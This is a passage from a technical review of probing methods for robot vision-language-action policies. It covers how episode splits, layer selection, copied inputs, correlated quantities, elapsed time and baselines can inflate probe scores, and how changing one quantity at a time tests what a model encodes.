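Testing on newly collected episodes also avoids the problem. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used 300 demonstrations to fit a progress probe on π0.5 and set an alarm threshold. They report an 80/20 split but don't say whether they divided frames or episodes. But they tested the alarm's failure detection on 600 separate runs of the policy, so overlap within the demonstrations could not inflate that result.

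Similarity between neighboring frames also makes a score look more certain than it is. Ten thousand frames from 50 episodes contain much less independent evidence than ten thousand unrelated frames. To allow for this, Molinari and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling blocks of consecutive steps, with the block length set to the cube root of the number of steps. Even for their full dataset of 66,931 steps, a block is only 40 steps long, while their episodes average 167. The intervals may therefore still be too narrow, and resampling whole episodes would be safer.

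### Picking the best of many layers

A probe's measured score is its true performance plus some chance error from which episodes ended up in the test set. Picking the highest of many scores favors layers whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose a model has 36 layers, each with a true R² of 0.70, and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.03. If the shifts were independent, the best layer would score about 0.76 on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers share the same test episodes and their scores tend to shift together. The inflation grows when researchers also choose among token groups and penalties, or when they have few episodes.

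The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report its score on another. *CARD* (2026), a study of vision-language models, does this for attention heads, which are subunits of a layer. It uses half of its 444 scenarios to fit probes and select the 56 best-scoring heads, and the other half only for the final evaluation.

Using separate data to choose where to probe is not yet standard in work on robot policies. Buurmeijer and colleagues report the best layer for each quantity, and *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the best combination of layer and token group for its position probes. Neither paper describes using separate data for the choice. The effect on the second paper's scores is probably small, because they are based on more than 900 scenes.

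### Robot states and actions in four VLAs

Buurmeijer and colleagues probed π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs movements as discrete tokens) on both LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeV2. For each of these seven combinations, they fitted a separate linear probe for each quantity at each layer of the backbone, leaving out the action expert. They scored the probes on a held-out 10% of the data.

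| Quantity | Result for the best layer |
|---|---|
| End-effector position | R² of 0.81 to 1.00 |
| End-effector orientation | R² of 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Commanded translation and rotation | Well below the corresponding state scores |
| Gripper state (open or closed) | Close to perfect accuracy |
| Gripper command | Accuracy varies more between models and datasets |

π0.5 had the highest average R² across the continuous quantities on both LIBERO and DROID, but it did not score highest on the gripper labels. The paper gives 50% as chance accuracy for those labels, which is correct only if "open" and "closed" are equally common.

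States were about as easy to predict on DROID as on LIBERO, but R² for actions was roughly a third lower. Noise in real-world action labels, described in the previous section, may be one reason. Buurmeijer and colleagues also suggest that the policies trained for LIBERO learned a comparatively rigid mapping from state to action, which would let a linear probe predict the command largely from the state. People who operate real robots may do different things in the same situation, which would make commands harder to predict from any single activation.

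The paper does not state whether the held-out 10% consisted of frames or whole episodes. If the authors split the data by frame, all the scores are probably too high. The gap between state and action scores would likely remain, since neighboring frames would raise both. The finding that state scores hold up on DROID would be less secure, because a split by frame never tests the probe on a new episode or room.

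*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* provides a partial check. It held out whole DROID episodes, and its probes for end-effector position reached an R² of 0.78 to 0.92 in three models, including π0.5. Two of those probes read the action expert instead of the backbone, so this is not a replication, but it does show that position scores on real-robot data can stay high under a stricter split. The models also differ in whether the backbone receives the robot's state as input (see the next section).

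### Gripper and object position in MolmoBot

The MolmoBot position probes in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* are more convincing because the test houses are new and the backbone receives only images and text. In each of 945 simulated scenes, the researchers moved the arm to ten positions and the target object to five. They paired the arm positions with the object positions, except where the two would have been within 12 cm of each other, so the horizontal position of one predicts almost nothing about that of the other (R² ≤ 0.02). They recorded the activations immediately after each move and fitted ridge probes to x, y and z in the robot's base frame.

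The best probe for the end effector reached an R² of 0.92 at layer 20, and the best one for the target object reached 0.75 at layer 21. The end-effector probe used activations at the short text labels that introduce each camera image and at the markers around them. This text is the same at every query, so any information about the arm there must have come from the images. The target probe used activations at the words of the instruction, which name the object. Averaging only the image patches would have revealed little about how the target moves within a scene at any layer.

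The paper also tested how many directions in activation space each probe needs by restricting the probe's predictions to their one, two or three main directions. R² rose sharply up to three directions and did not improve after that, so the paper concludes that three dimensions are necessary and sufficient.

Three directions are enough partly because of the method. A linear probe with three outputs has three columns of weights, so it can't use more than three directions. The need for all three is the informative result, because it means the probe does not recover one coordinate from a direction it already uses for another. Other directions could carry copies of the same information, so the result does not show that the backbone stores position in only three dimensions.

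### Total and within-scene R²

A probe can get a high R² across many scenes by identifying the scene instead of tracking the object. Suppose an object sits at 38, 40 and 42 cm in one room and at 58, 60 and 62 cm in another. A probe that always outputs 40 in the first room and 60 in the second has a total squared error of 16, compared with 616 for predicting the overall mean of 50. Its R² is 1 − 16/616 = 0.97, even though its output doesn't change when the object moves within a room.

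Within-scene R² removes this advantage. Researchers subtract each scene's mean true position from the true positions and its mean predicted position from the predicted ones, then compute R² on what remains. After this subtraction, the example probe's predictions are all 0, and it scores 0.

For MolmoBot, the end-effector score stayed at 0.92 when the scene means were removed, but the target score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The arm moved through a large volume in every scene, so differences between scenes contributed little to the end-effector's total variance. Part of the target's total score came from predicting each scene's table height.

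The within-scene score of 0.57 probably understates how well the backbone tracks horizontal movement. The target varies only horizontally within a scene, but any variation in the predicted height still counts as error. But the score doesn't penalize constant offsets. If a probe places an object 5 cm too far to the left throughout a scene, subtracting the means removes that error. Total R² is better for judging absolute position, and within-scene R² is better for judging whether the prediction follows the object.

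Scoring within scenes also shows where in the network the information becomes decodable. The end effector's position was decodable from the first layer. On the instruction tokens, the target's score stayed at or below zero until layer 12 and peaked between layers 18 and 21. Total R² could have been positive at much earlier layers from differences in table height alone.

The same correction works for other groupings. *inr2action* (2026) describes a model that predicts a robot's actions from a compressed record of a whole episode. The model's overall R² could have come from the instruction, which is the same for every episode of a task. Within each of 16 tasks, R² stayed positive but ranged from about 0.19 for inserting a peg to 0.80 for stopping a cube.

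### From R² to centimeters

R² measures error relative to how much the quantity varies in the test data. If the predictions have no overall bias, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

error = s × √(1 − R²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values. An error of 1 cm gives an R² of 0.75 if the object's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and 0.99 if it has one of 10 cm. Two datasets can therefore give very different scores for equally precise probes.

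The R² for the MolmoBot arm positions can be roughly converted to an error in centimeters. The researchers drew the positions from a box 40 cm deep, 60 cm wide and 35 cm high. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, which gives 11.5, 17.3 and 10.1 cm for the three axes, or 23.1 cm combined. The backbone's R² of 0.92 therefore corresponds to a typical error of 23.1 × √0.08 ≈ 6.5 cm in three dimensions, or just under 4 cm per axis. This fits the paper's description of the per-axis error as within the gripper's width.

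The action expert, which receives the joint angles, reached an R² of 0.998 for the same positions. The formula gives an error of about 1.0 cm, and the paper reports 1.1 cm. The backbone's error is about six times as large, enough to miss a small object, even though the two R² scores look similar.

A probe can have a higher R² than another and still have a larger error. MolmoBot's probe for distances between 15 and 70 cm had an R² of 0.84 and an error of about 3.6 cm. Its probe for distances below 15 cm had a smaller error, 1.3 cm, but a lower R², about 0.7, because those distances varied much less.

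## Copied inputs, correlated quantities and other sources of misleading scores

A probe can score well on new episodes for reasons that have little to do with its label. The activation may contain a copy of an input, another quantity correlated with the labeled one, or the time since the episode began. A flexible probe may also compute the labeled quantity from activations that hold little more than the camera image. Researchers can test each possibility by measuring how well a simpler baseline predicts the same label.

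### Copied inputs

MolmoBot's action expert receives the joint angles, which determine the end effector's position. The R² of 0.998 for that position therefore mainly shows that the action expert retained information from its input. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a nearly perfect score for the end effector at every layer of the action expert. The target object's position, which reaches the action expert only through the backbone, does not become decodable there until layer 18.

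The remedy is to fit the same probe to the raw inputs and see how much the activations improve on it. The paper does not report this comparison, and the outcome is hard to guess because position is not a linear function of joint angle. Suppose that an arm with a single link, 1 m long, swings between −60° and 60°, with every angle equally likely. At angle θ, its tip is sin θ meters to the side of the base and cos θ meters ahead of it. A linear probe on θ gets

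- an R² of 0.997 for the sideways position, which is nearly proportional to θ over this range, and
- an R² of 0 for the forward position, which is the same for a swing to the left as for an equal swing to the right.

Predicting the forward position well from the activations would show that the network had transformed its input, but the transformation could be trivial. Two untrained units that compute max(0, θ) and max(0, −θ) raise the forward score from 0 to 0.95, because their outputs sum to the size of the angle. A fair comparison therefore also includes an untrained network with the same inputs.

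Comparing MolmoBot's two streams is a rough substitute for probing the raw inputs, since only the action expert receives the joint angles. For end-effector position, the backbone scores 0.92 and the action expert 0.998, so most of the information is also available from the images. For the hand's orientation on recorded states, the backbone scores only 0.31 and the action expert 0.87. Most of that difference presumably comes from the joint readings.

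π0.5 poses the same problem in its backbone, because the prompt contains the robot's state as text. This may explain part of its lead over π0, whose backbone receives no state, in the probes of Buurmeijer and colleagues. The right baseline here is a probe on the list of binned numbers. A probe on the averaged vectors of the prompt's tokens would be too weak, because averaging loses track of which number belongs to which joint. Researchers could also record activations with the same fixed state in every prompt. Anything a probe still recovered would have to come from the images, although the policy would be working with mismatched inputs that it never met in training.

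Commands can leak in a similar way. An action expert that uses flow matching takes a partly refined action chunk as input, and by the last step that input is almost the finished answer. In a common formulation, the input at refinement time τ is

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where A is the action and ε is random noise with variance 1. With ten steps, the last one starts at τ = 0.9. If the gripper command is +1 or −1 equally often, its variance is also 1, and a linear probe on the input alone gets an R² of 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99. A high score for the command at the last step therefore says little about what the network computed from the scene.

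### Copying the present to predict the future

When labels describe the future, a regression can also score well by copying present values, because an object at rest will still be in the same place a moment later. Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AdaPolicy* when they tested whether a new training method makes a policy's activations more informative about the future. Their policy outputs an action chunk and an "evolved state", an updated version of the tokens that describe the current observation. During training, the evolved state is also used to predict the next chunk.

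To test the method, Yang and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict where the target object will be, in image pixels. They removed every segment in which the object did not move, so that a probe could not succeed by copying the object's current position. They held out whole episodes, and they fed the network pure noise in place of a partly refined action, which prevented the leak described above.

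| Average probe error (pixels) | Ordinary policy | AdaPolicy |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking, input tokens | 16.38 | 10.20 |
| Block stacking, evolved state | 15.76 | 9.45 |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks, input tokens | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks, evolved state | 2.67 | 2.48 |

On MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, which policy's evolved state gives the smaller error depends on how far ahead the probe must predict. At four steps, when the current position is still a good guess, the ordinary policy's state gave a slightly smaller error than AdaPolicy's (1.33 against 1.43 pixels). At sixteen steps, AdaPolicy's state gave the smaller error (3.24 against 3.87 pixels).

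The paper also measured copying directly, by comparing the evolved state with the input tokens. In the ordinary policy, their cosine similarity was 0.9977, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, so probing the evolved state is almost the same as probing the input. Next-chunk training lowered this similarity to 0.9650 and raised the evolved state's similarity to the next observation's tokens from 0.65 to 0.94.

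Removing stationary segments does not stop a probe from extrapolating. If the activations encode an object's position and velocity, a linear probe can add the two to predict the object's position in the near future, even if the activations contain no information about what the robot will do next. A probe on the current position and velocity would show how well extrapolation predicts future positions. Yang and colleagues include a simple baseline for predicted actions, which repeats the previous chunk. The ordinary policy's evolved state did about as well as this baseline, while AdaPolicy's did better. They report no such baseline for object positions.

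### Quantities absent from any single input

Copying is a less likely explanation when no single input contains the labeled quantity. The direction from the gripper to the target, for example, depends on two positions. A probe on MolmoBot's backbone predicted this direction with a median error of 11.7°. Always guessing the average direction gave an error of 33.1°, and guessing each scene's average gave 19.0°. The scene average is harder to beat because it assumes perfect knowledge of the scene.

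Contact is a less clear case. It can't be read from the joint angles, but it is nearly visible in an image of the fingers around an object. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* detected contact from activations at the wrist camera's image patches in the backbone's first layer. Activations from the other camera and from text tokens predicted contact about as well only in the middle layers. The later layers may therefore spread the information to other tokens rather than create it.

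Policies with memory allow a stronger test. A walking robot has no sensor for how slippery the floor is, but its feet slide farther on ice than on carpet after the same command. A recurrent policy's hidden state carries information from one time step to the next, so if a probe recovers friction from it, the network must have retained evidence from earlier readings. The same holds for the weight of an object in a robot's hand. The raw-input baseline must receive the same history of readings as the policy, because a probe that sees only the current reading would be too weak a comparison.

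### Correlated quantities

Suppose that a feature encodes only how far the gripper has closed. Robots usually lift an object after grasping it, so closure and height rise together, and a probe for height can succeed on a feature that contains no separate information about height. Let c be closure and h be height, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The feature is f = c, and the best linear prediction of height from it is

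ĥ = ρf = 0.9c.

The average squared error is 1 − ρ² = 0.19, so R² = 0.81.

Partial regression removes the contribution of closure:

1. Predict height from closure and keep the remainder, r = h − 0.9c.
2. Predict each activation from closure and keep the remainders.
3. Fit the probe to predict r from the remaining activations.

For the feature in the example, nothing remains after step 2, so the R² is 0. If the feature had encoded height itself, the remainder would have been r and the R² would have been 1.

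Conditional probing reaches nearly the same answer by a different route. It fits one probe to the known quantity alone and another to the known quantity and the activations a together. The share of the unexplained variance that the activations account for is

partial R² = [R²(c, a) − R²(c)] / [1 − R²(c)].

This version is convenient when the baseline has many parts, such as all the joint angles plus the step number.

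Strong correlations make the partial R² sensitive to noise. If noise makes up 5% of the variance of the height label, no probe can exceed a total R² of 0.95, and the partial R² cannot exceed (0.95 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.74. A low partial R² can also mean that the data contain too few cases in which height and closure change independently. If the two always change together, no regression can separate them, and researchers have to move objects to vary one without the other, as the next section describes.

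Both methods remove only what the baseline can predict, so a linear baseline removes only linear relationships. For example, the MolmoBot study regressed the direction to the target on the two positions and the distance, and a probe still predicted the residual with an R² of 0.3 to 0.5 per component. The direction is the difference between the positions divided by the distance, and a weighted sum of the positions and distance cannot reproduce that ratio. The result therefore shows that part of the ratio can be read linearly from the backbone, so the probe is not merely subtracting one position from the other. The backbone could still have computed the ratio from the positions.

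A simpler check is to use data in which the competing quantity does not vary. A probe for short distances might only be detecting contact, since the gripper touches the object only when it is close to it. In the study, the error was practically unchanged on states in which the object touched only its supporting surface, at 1.46 cm against 1.45 cm.

### How redundant robot logs are

Correlations this strong are common, because a robot's joints rarely move independently. In *Motion Primitive Discovery in a Humanoid Robot via Self-Organising Maps*, Gregor and Farkaš (2026) logged 108 variables from a simulated NICO humanoid performing seven scripted actions. They discarded 51 as unsuitable, including trial labels, duplicates and absolute positions. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of the other 57 over nearly 1.3 million frames, grouped the variables that varied together,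 and kept 22 to represent the groups.

The number of groups depends on how similar variables must be to share one. This robot's variables are especially redundant because four control values move its 13 finger joints in fixed proportions. If a feature followed one finger joint, a probe for another would score almost as well. In such cases, "hand closure" is a more accurate label than the name of a joint.

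Two-armed robots show similar redundancy. Wu, Guan and Yang (2026), in *ACiT*, analyzed the commands to 14 joints in simulated demonstrations. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the data occupy:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a PR of 2. If one has nine times the variance of the other, the PR is (9 + 1)² / (9² + 1²) = 1.22.

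| Task | Participation ratio (maximum 14) | Mean correlation between arms, same moment | Same, at the best time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hand over a block | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Pick up two bottles | 2.71 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Place two shoes | 4.42 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

In the pot-lifting task, a feature that followed one joint of the left arm would, on average, predict a joint of the right arm with an R² of at least 0.80² = 0.64. A researcher who probed only the right arm could easily mislabel the feature.

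The participation ratio somewhat overstates the redundancy. Wu and colleagues did not rescale the joints to equal variance, so joints that move a lot dominate the calculation, and small but possibly important movements of other joints barely count. The correlations in the last column of the table are also higher because they tried shifts of up to 45 frames in either direction and kept the best. Such a search can find a high correlation between slowly changing signals even when they have no real connection.

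### Slow drift and elapsed time

Two series that drift slowly often correlate by chance. Suppose that an episode has 150 frames, and that both an activation and a label correlate at 0.95 with their own values one frame earlier. For judging the correlation between the two, the 150 frames are worth only about

150 × (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²) ≈ 8

independent observations. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 0.36, compared with 0.08 for 150 independent frames. A significance test that treats the frames as independent would declare more than half of all unrelated pairs to be related.

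Neuroscientists ran into this problem when searching for neurons that encode "action values", the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Many studies had reported such neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, because their firing rates correlated with values estimated from the animal's choices. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although its significance threshold implied a false-positive rate of just under 10%. The analysis also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so under those conditions a positive result carried almost no information about whether a neuron encoded one.

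Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then reanalyzed recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, with a method that allows for drift. Earlier work had identified action-value neurons in those recordings, but the new analysis detected none. They also pointed out that a neuron that encodes the probability of choosing an action can be mistaken for one that encodes the action's value, because the two quantities are correlated. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, also states that a genuine correlation is often hard to demonstrate when both signals fluctuate slowly. It describes a permutation test that compares a neuron's activity with behavior from other sessions, where any match must be a coincidence.

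The robot equivalent is to pair the activations from one episode with the labels from another. Holding out whole episodes already removes much of the risk of a misleading score, because a chance match in one episode is unlikely to recur in the next. The risk remains when researchers have only a few episodes, or when they compare thousands of features with a label and keep the best match.

Holding out episodes does not prevent misleading scores when every episode follows the same course. In a typical pick-and-place episode, the gripper starts open above the table, descends, grasps the object and finally releases it. Any feature that tracks elapsed time will therefore predict height, closure and task phase even in new episodes. Swapping labels between episodes at the same step number preserves this common course, so the score on swapped labels estimates how much of the original score elapsed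 time alone could explain. Researchers can also fit a probe to the step number directly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* plots its probe scores for contact against two baselines, one based on the timing of task phases and the other on gripper closure.

### Probe capacity and untrained networks

A large enough neural network could learn to find the gripper in raw pixels. Its success as a probe would show that the pixels contain the gripper's position, but nothing about the policy. This is the main reason for preferring linear probes, and researchers who use larger ones need to show that the probe isn't computing the quantity itself.

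One check is the control task, which comes from research on language models. The experimenter replaces the true labels with random ones and refits the probe. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the true ones is weak evidence about what the activations encode. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this check on π0.5's task-progress signal, using small neural networks of increasing width as probes. Even the widest probes did much better on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

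The value of this check depends on how the labels are randomized. In the original control tasks, each word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can memorize the labels and reuse them on test sentences. Robot frames rarely repeat exactly, so if labels are shuffled frame by frame, a probe of any size should score about zero on held-out episodes, and the control adds little to an ordinary held-out test. A closer equivalent would give each scene one random number and test the probe on other frames from the same scenes. The score would measure how much a probe can gain by recognizing the scene.

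Shuffling also destroys every real pattern, including the passage of time. A probe that tracks elapsed time or visible changes in the scene can therefore produce a large gap. At the same layer, for example, the linear probe's output depended little on which object the instruction named.

Another baseline keeps the network's architecture but gives it random weights. Random layers mix their input but keep most of it, and their nonlinear steps can make new quantities linearly decodable, as the two untrained units in the one-link arm did. Whatever a probe recovers from an untrained network comes from the inputs and the architecture. A simpler baseline is a random projection, which multiplies the data by a fixed random matrix and, with enough output dimensions, preserves most of the distances between data points.

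An untrained network is a weak baseline for a VLA with a pretrained backbone. To isolate the effect of robot training, Bhardwaj and colleagues also probed PaliGemma, the pretrained model on which π0.5 builds. They could decode progress from PaliGemma too, but less accurately than from π0.5 either before or after its final fine-tuning on the benchmark. Robot training evidently strengthened a signal that was already in the pretrained model.

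### A case study: predicting success

A study of whether policies encode their chances of success shows what these baselines add. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, used 1,400 successful and failed episodes from one LIBERO suite. In a successful episode of T steps, they labeled step t with

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t),

which rises to 1 at the end and is about 0.37 at 100 steps before it. In failed episodes v is always 0. They fitted linear probes to several sets of features and tested them on new episodes of familiar tasks and on new tasks.

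| Features | R², new episodes | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image encoder) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text encoder) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Proprioception | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the episode | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

π0.5's score looks impressive compared with that of proprioception, but much less so compared with that of the random projection, whose untrained features reach three quarters of it. The paper does not state what data the random projection took as input, which makes this baseline harder to interpret. If the input was camera images, much of the label would be predictable from simple visual differences between frames.

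π0.5's features do add something. Adding them to the random projection should give an R² of at least 0.74, so by the formula for conditional probing they account for at least (0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 41%, of the variance that the projection leaves unexplained. But most of this gain does not depend on learning to control a robot, because DINOv2 and CLIP come within 0.07 of π0.5. The best π0.5 features also came from its vision encoder, not from the layers that combine images with the instruction. The table gives each model's best layer, which slightly favors models with many layers to choose from.

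The near-zero scores for progress are weaker evidence than they seem, because dividing the step number by the episode's length hides how long an episode has lasted. Most successful episodes ended within 150 steps, while failures could run to 300, so the plain step number would probably have been a stronger baseline.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with elapsed time more convincingly by comparing pairs of frames from the same task and the same step, with labels at least 0.2 apart. Their main probe gave the higher score to the correct frame in 94% of 4,605 pairs, which neither the task nor elapsed time can explain. Their "label shuffle" control scored 50%, but it had to because it randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as better, so it doesn't test whether the probe is too flexible.

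The matched pairs still allow a visual explanation. At the same step, a robot that will soon succeed has often moved the object closer to its goal, and a probe could detect this in the image. A probe on the true object positions, which the simulator provides, would show how much of the result this explains. The instruction seems to matter less. Replacing it with another task's instruction lowered one probe's score in 54% of cases, and lowered the score from a second fit of the same kind in only 45%.

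The probe also helped select actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 action chunks, and the simulator ran the first five actions of each. Proposals that completed the task ranked first. If there were none, proposals were ranked by the sum of the simulator's reward and the probe's score, each rescaled. Compared with a random choice among 16 proposals, this raised success from 33.7% to 44.3% at pushing a plate and from 36.0% to 44.0% at placing a bottle on a rack, but only from 37.3% to 39.3% at opening a drawer.

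These gains may owe little to the probe, because the random choice did not use the simulator's rewards or trial outcomes. A comparison with a selector that had the simulator's information but not the probe would have shown whether the probe helped, but the paper does not report one. Even a clear benefit would show only that an outside program can use the information the probe reads. Interventions on activations, covered in a later section, can test whether π0.5 itself uses it.

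### What each baseline rules out

A baseline rules out an explanation only if the policy's activations score clearly higher than it does.

| Baseline or control | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw inputs | The activations only carry a copy of an input | An untrained layer would transform the input just as well |
| Network with random weights, or a random projection | The inputs and architecture suffice | Pretraining on images and text supplies the information |
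| General image encoder, or the backbone before robot training | Generic visual features suffice | The probe relies on a correlated quantity |
| Partial regression or conditional probing | The feature encodes only a known correlated quantity | Nonlinear relationships, or quantities nobody logged |
| Each scene's average value | The probe only recognizes the scene | Copying, or correlation within a scene |
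| Labels from other episodes at the same step | Slow drift, or a time course common to all episodes | Correlated differences between episodes |
| Pairs from the same task and step | Task identity or elapsed time | Other visible differences between episodes |
| Current value as a forecast | The probe copies the present to predict the future | Extrapolation from the current velocity |
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorizes its labels | Copying, correlation or elapsed time |

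## Changing one physical quantity at a time

Statistical adjustment can separate two quantities only if they sometimes differ in the data. Suppose that in 1,000 frames, the gripper is closed and touching the object in 340, open and not touching it in 640, and either closed without touching it or open while touching it in only 20. A probe that tracks only gripper closure would label contact correctly in 98% of the frames, and any adjustment for closure would depend on the other 20. In a simulator, researchers can produce as many frames of the two rare combinations as they want by placing the object against open fingers or removing it from closed ones. On a test set in which all four combinations are equally common, the same probe would score 50%.

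Adjustment also covers only the quantities that someone logged or thought to match. The frames that Zhang and colleagues matched by task and time step could still differ in anything else the cameras showed. If researchers move one object and leave the rest of the scene alone, the lighting, the arm's pose, the elapsed time and anything nobody recorded all stay the same.

### Weak and strong decodability

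Bhardwaj and colleagues give separate names to the evidence from similar data and the evidence from deliberate changes. Let ζ(x) be the physical quantity for input x, z(x) the activation, and φ the probe. The probe's average error on K examples is

R = (1/K) Σₖ L(φ(z(xₖ)), ζ(xₖ)),

where L is the error on one example, such as the squared difference.

- A quantity is weakly decodable if R is low on held-out data from the same distribution as the fitting data.
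- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, also has a low error after a transformation T changes the inputs on which the quantity depends. T(xₖ) then replaces xₖ in both places in the formula, so the probe has to match the new true value.

Their example is a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction. If every instruction in the fitting data names the red mug, a probe that always outputs the mug's height will do well on new episodes. If the mug stands on a 20 cm shelf and a blue bowl stands on the table, changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" lowers the correct output by 20 cm, but this probe's output doesn't change.

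Testing on new episodes or in new rooms can't expose such a shortcut if the usual correlations persist there. Testing for strong decodability can expose it, but only for the transformation the researchers chose. For example, a probe may track a change of instruction but fail when the object moves. The test also requires the true value after the change, which is easy to get for a position but hard for progress. A complementary test changes something the quantity doesn't depend on and checks that the probe's output stays the same.

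### Crossing arm poses with object positions

In an ordinary pick-and-place episode, the gripper approaches the object and then carries it, so the position of one is a good predictor of the position of the other. While the gripper holds the object, the offset between them barely changes, so a probe that recovers one position also recovers the other.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* breaks this link in its MolmoBot position data by pairing each of ten arm poses with each of five object placements in every scene, which leaves an R² of at most 0.02 between the horizontal coordinates of the gripper and the object. Each arm pose was chosen by drawing a random point above the workspace and computing joint angles that would bring the gripper there. The pose was kept only if the gripper came within 1.5 cm of the point and the arm intersected nothing.

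Because of this design, the target probe's within-scene R² of 0.57 can't come from the arm's position. The gripper's height is less independent of the object's height, because the researchers drew it from 5 to 40 cm above the object's resting position, so a higher table raises both. Subtracting each scene's mean removes that connection.

For a second dataset, the researchers moved only the object, to up to 15 new places in each of 906 scenes. Right after a move, the arm is still in the scene's usual starting pose, so the object's position determines its distance from the gripper, and a probe for distance might only be detecting position. The crossed data avoid this problem because the same distance occurs at many positions, but they exclude cases where the gripper and object are less than 12 cm apart, which is the range where grasping happens. The researchers therefore checked the short-distance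 probe by comparing its direction in activation space with the subspaces that encode the positions of the arm and the object. Less than 3% of the probe's direction lay in those subspaces.

### Contact at unnatural moments

The study's contact probe reached 91.3% accuracy (against a 65% baseline) on ordinary episodes. In these episodes, contact usually occurs with the gripper closed and at a predictable point in the task, so the score alone does not show whether the probe tracks contact, gripper closure, or timing within the task.

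To separate them, the researchers ran two tests on 123 episodes, stopping each episode at up to four poses per test. They held the arm still and moved the object 1 cm at a time along the line between it and the gripper. In the early-touch test, they started while the policy was commanding an open gripper and moved the object toward the gripper until the two touched. In the induced-slip test, they started with the gripper touching the object, usually in a closed grasp, and moved the object away until contact ended. They continued each test for three steps after contact changed and rendered new images for both cameras after every step. As a control, they repeated both tests with the gripper forced into the opposite state.

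| Test | Gripper | True contact label | Output of a probe that tracks only closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early touch | Open | Changes from no to yes | No throughout |
| Early touch, control | Forced closed | Changes from no to yes | Yes throughout |
| Induced slip | Usually closed | Changes from yes to no | Yes throughout |
| Induced slip, control | Forced open | Changes from yes to no | No throughout |

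The researchers never fitted the probe to altered states, and they scored each pose with a version fitted without data from that pose's house, so this is a test of strong decodability. They report that the probe still decoded contact well above chance during early touches and slips, and conclude that the backbone encodes contact itself rather than a proxy for task timing. The arm's pose and the elapsed time don't change within a series, so neither could make the probe's output follow the object. The probe also couldn't rely on seeing the object move with the hand, because right after a teleport the policy receives only current frames.

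"Well above chance" is a weaker result than 91.3%. Some of the original accuracy may have come from the usual correlations, although the unfamiliar images could also have lowered the score.

The experiment does not separate contact from closeness. A probe that tracked whether the object was within a centimeter or two of the fingers would change its output at nearly the same step as the true label. Testing objects of different widths could help, because a wide object's center is farther from the fingers at first touch than a narrow object's. If the probe's output changed at first touch for both, distance between centers could not explain the change.

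### Freezing the view

Task phase allows the complementary test because a brief pause does not change it. The researchers queried MolmoBot twice at each of about 800 moments from more than 120 episodes, once with its normal two frames per camera, taken eight steps apart, and once with the current frame shown twice, so that nothing appeared to move. For the place phase, they used the last query before the release.

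The effect on the action expert's phase probe (balanced accuracy 0.92 on ordinary episodes) and on the gripper commands varied by phase.

| True phase | Decoded phase with a frozen view | Share of executed steps commanding a closed gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Shifts toward grasp | Up 43 percentage points |
| Grasp | Mostly unchanged | Up |
| Transport | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged |
| Place | Mostly unchanged | Down 68 percentage points |

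The robot executes eight steps per query, so the frozen view added about three and a half closed-gripper steps during reach and removed about five and a half during place. The current images, joint angles and instruction were identical in the two queries, so the earlier frames caused the difference, most likely through the motion visible when they are compared with the current frames.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* offers an explanation. MolmoBot does not receive its previous actions, so it can't count steps and has to infer the phase again at every query. In the demonstrations, the arm presumably stops when the gripper opens or closes. A still arm would then be a sign that the gripper is about to act, and the policy issues the matching command. But freezing the view during transport did not make the gripper open, so the policy must also respond to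 another cue, perhaps whether the object is above its destination.

During reach, the probe fails this test when its output is compared with the true phase. But the policy's commands shifted in the same direction as the probe's output, toward closing the gripper. The probe seems to have tracked the policy's mistaken estimate of the phase, which would be more useful to someone monitoring the robot than the true phase. During place, the commands changed a great deal but the decoded phase hardly changed, probably because the "place" label covers both lowering the object and releasing it. Separate labels for lowering and releasing might have captured the change.

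Pauses also cause errors in policies with longer memories. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), researchers held the robot's arm for 100 steps and controlled which frames of the pause the policy received. In one condition, the policy received only the 5 to 16 frames in which the arm was settling. On a task that involves swinging a cube repeatedly, most failures in that condition were presses made too early (17 of 23 for one policy and 11 of 16 for another). According to the paper, the policies behaved as if a few still frames already counted as progress.

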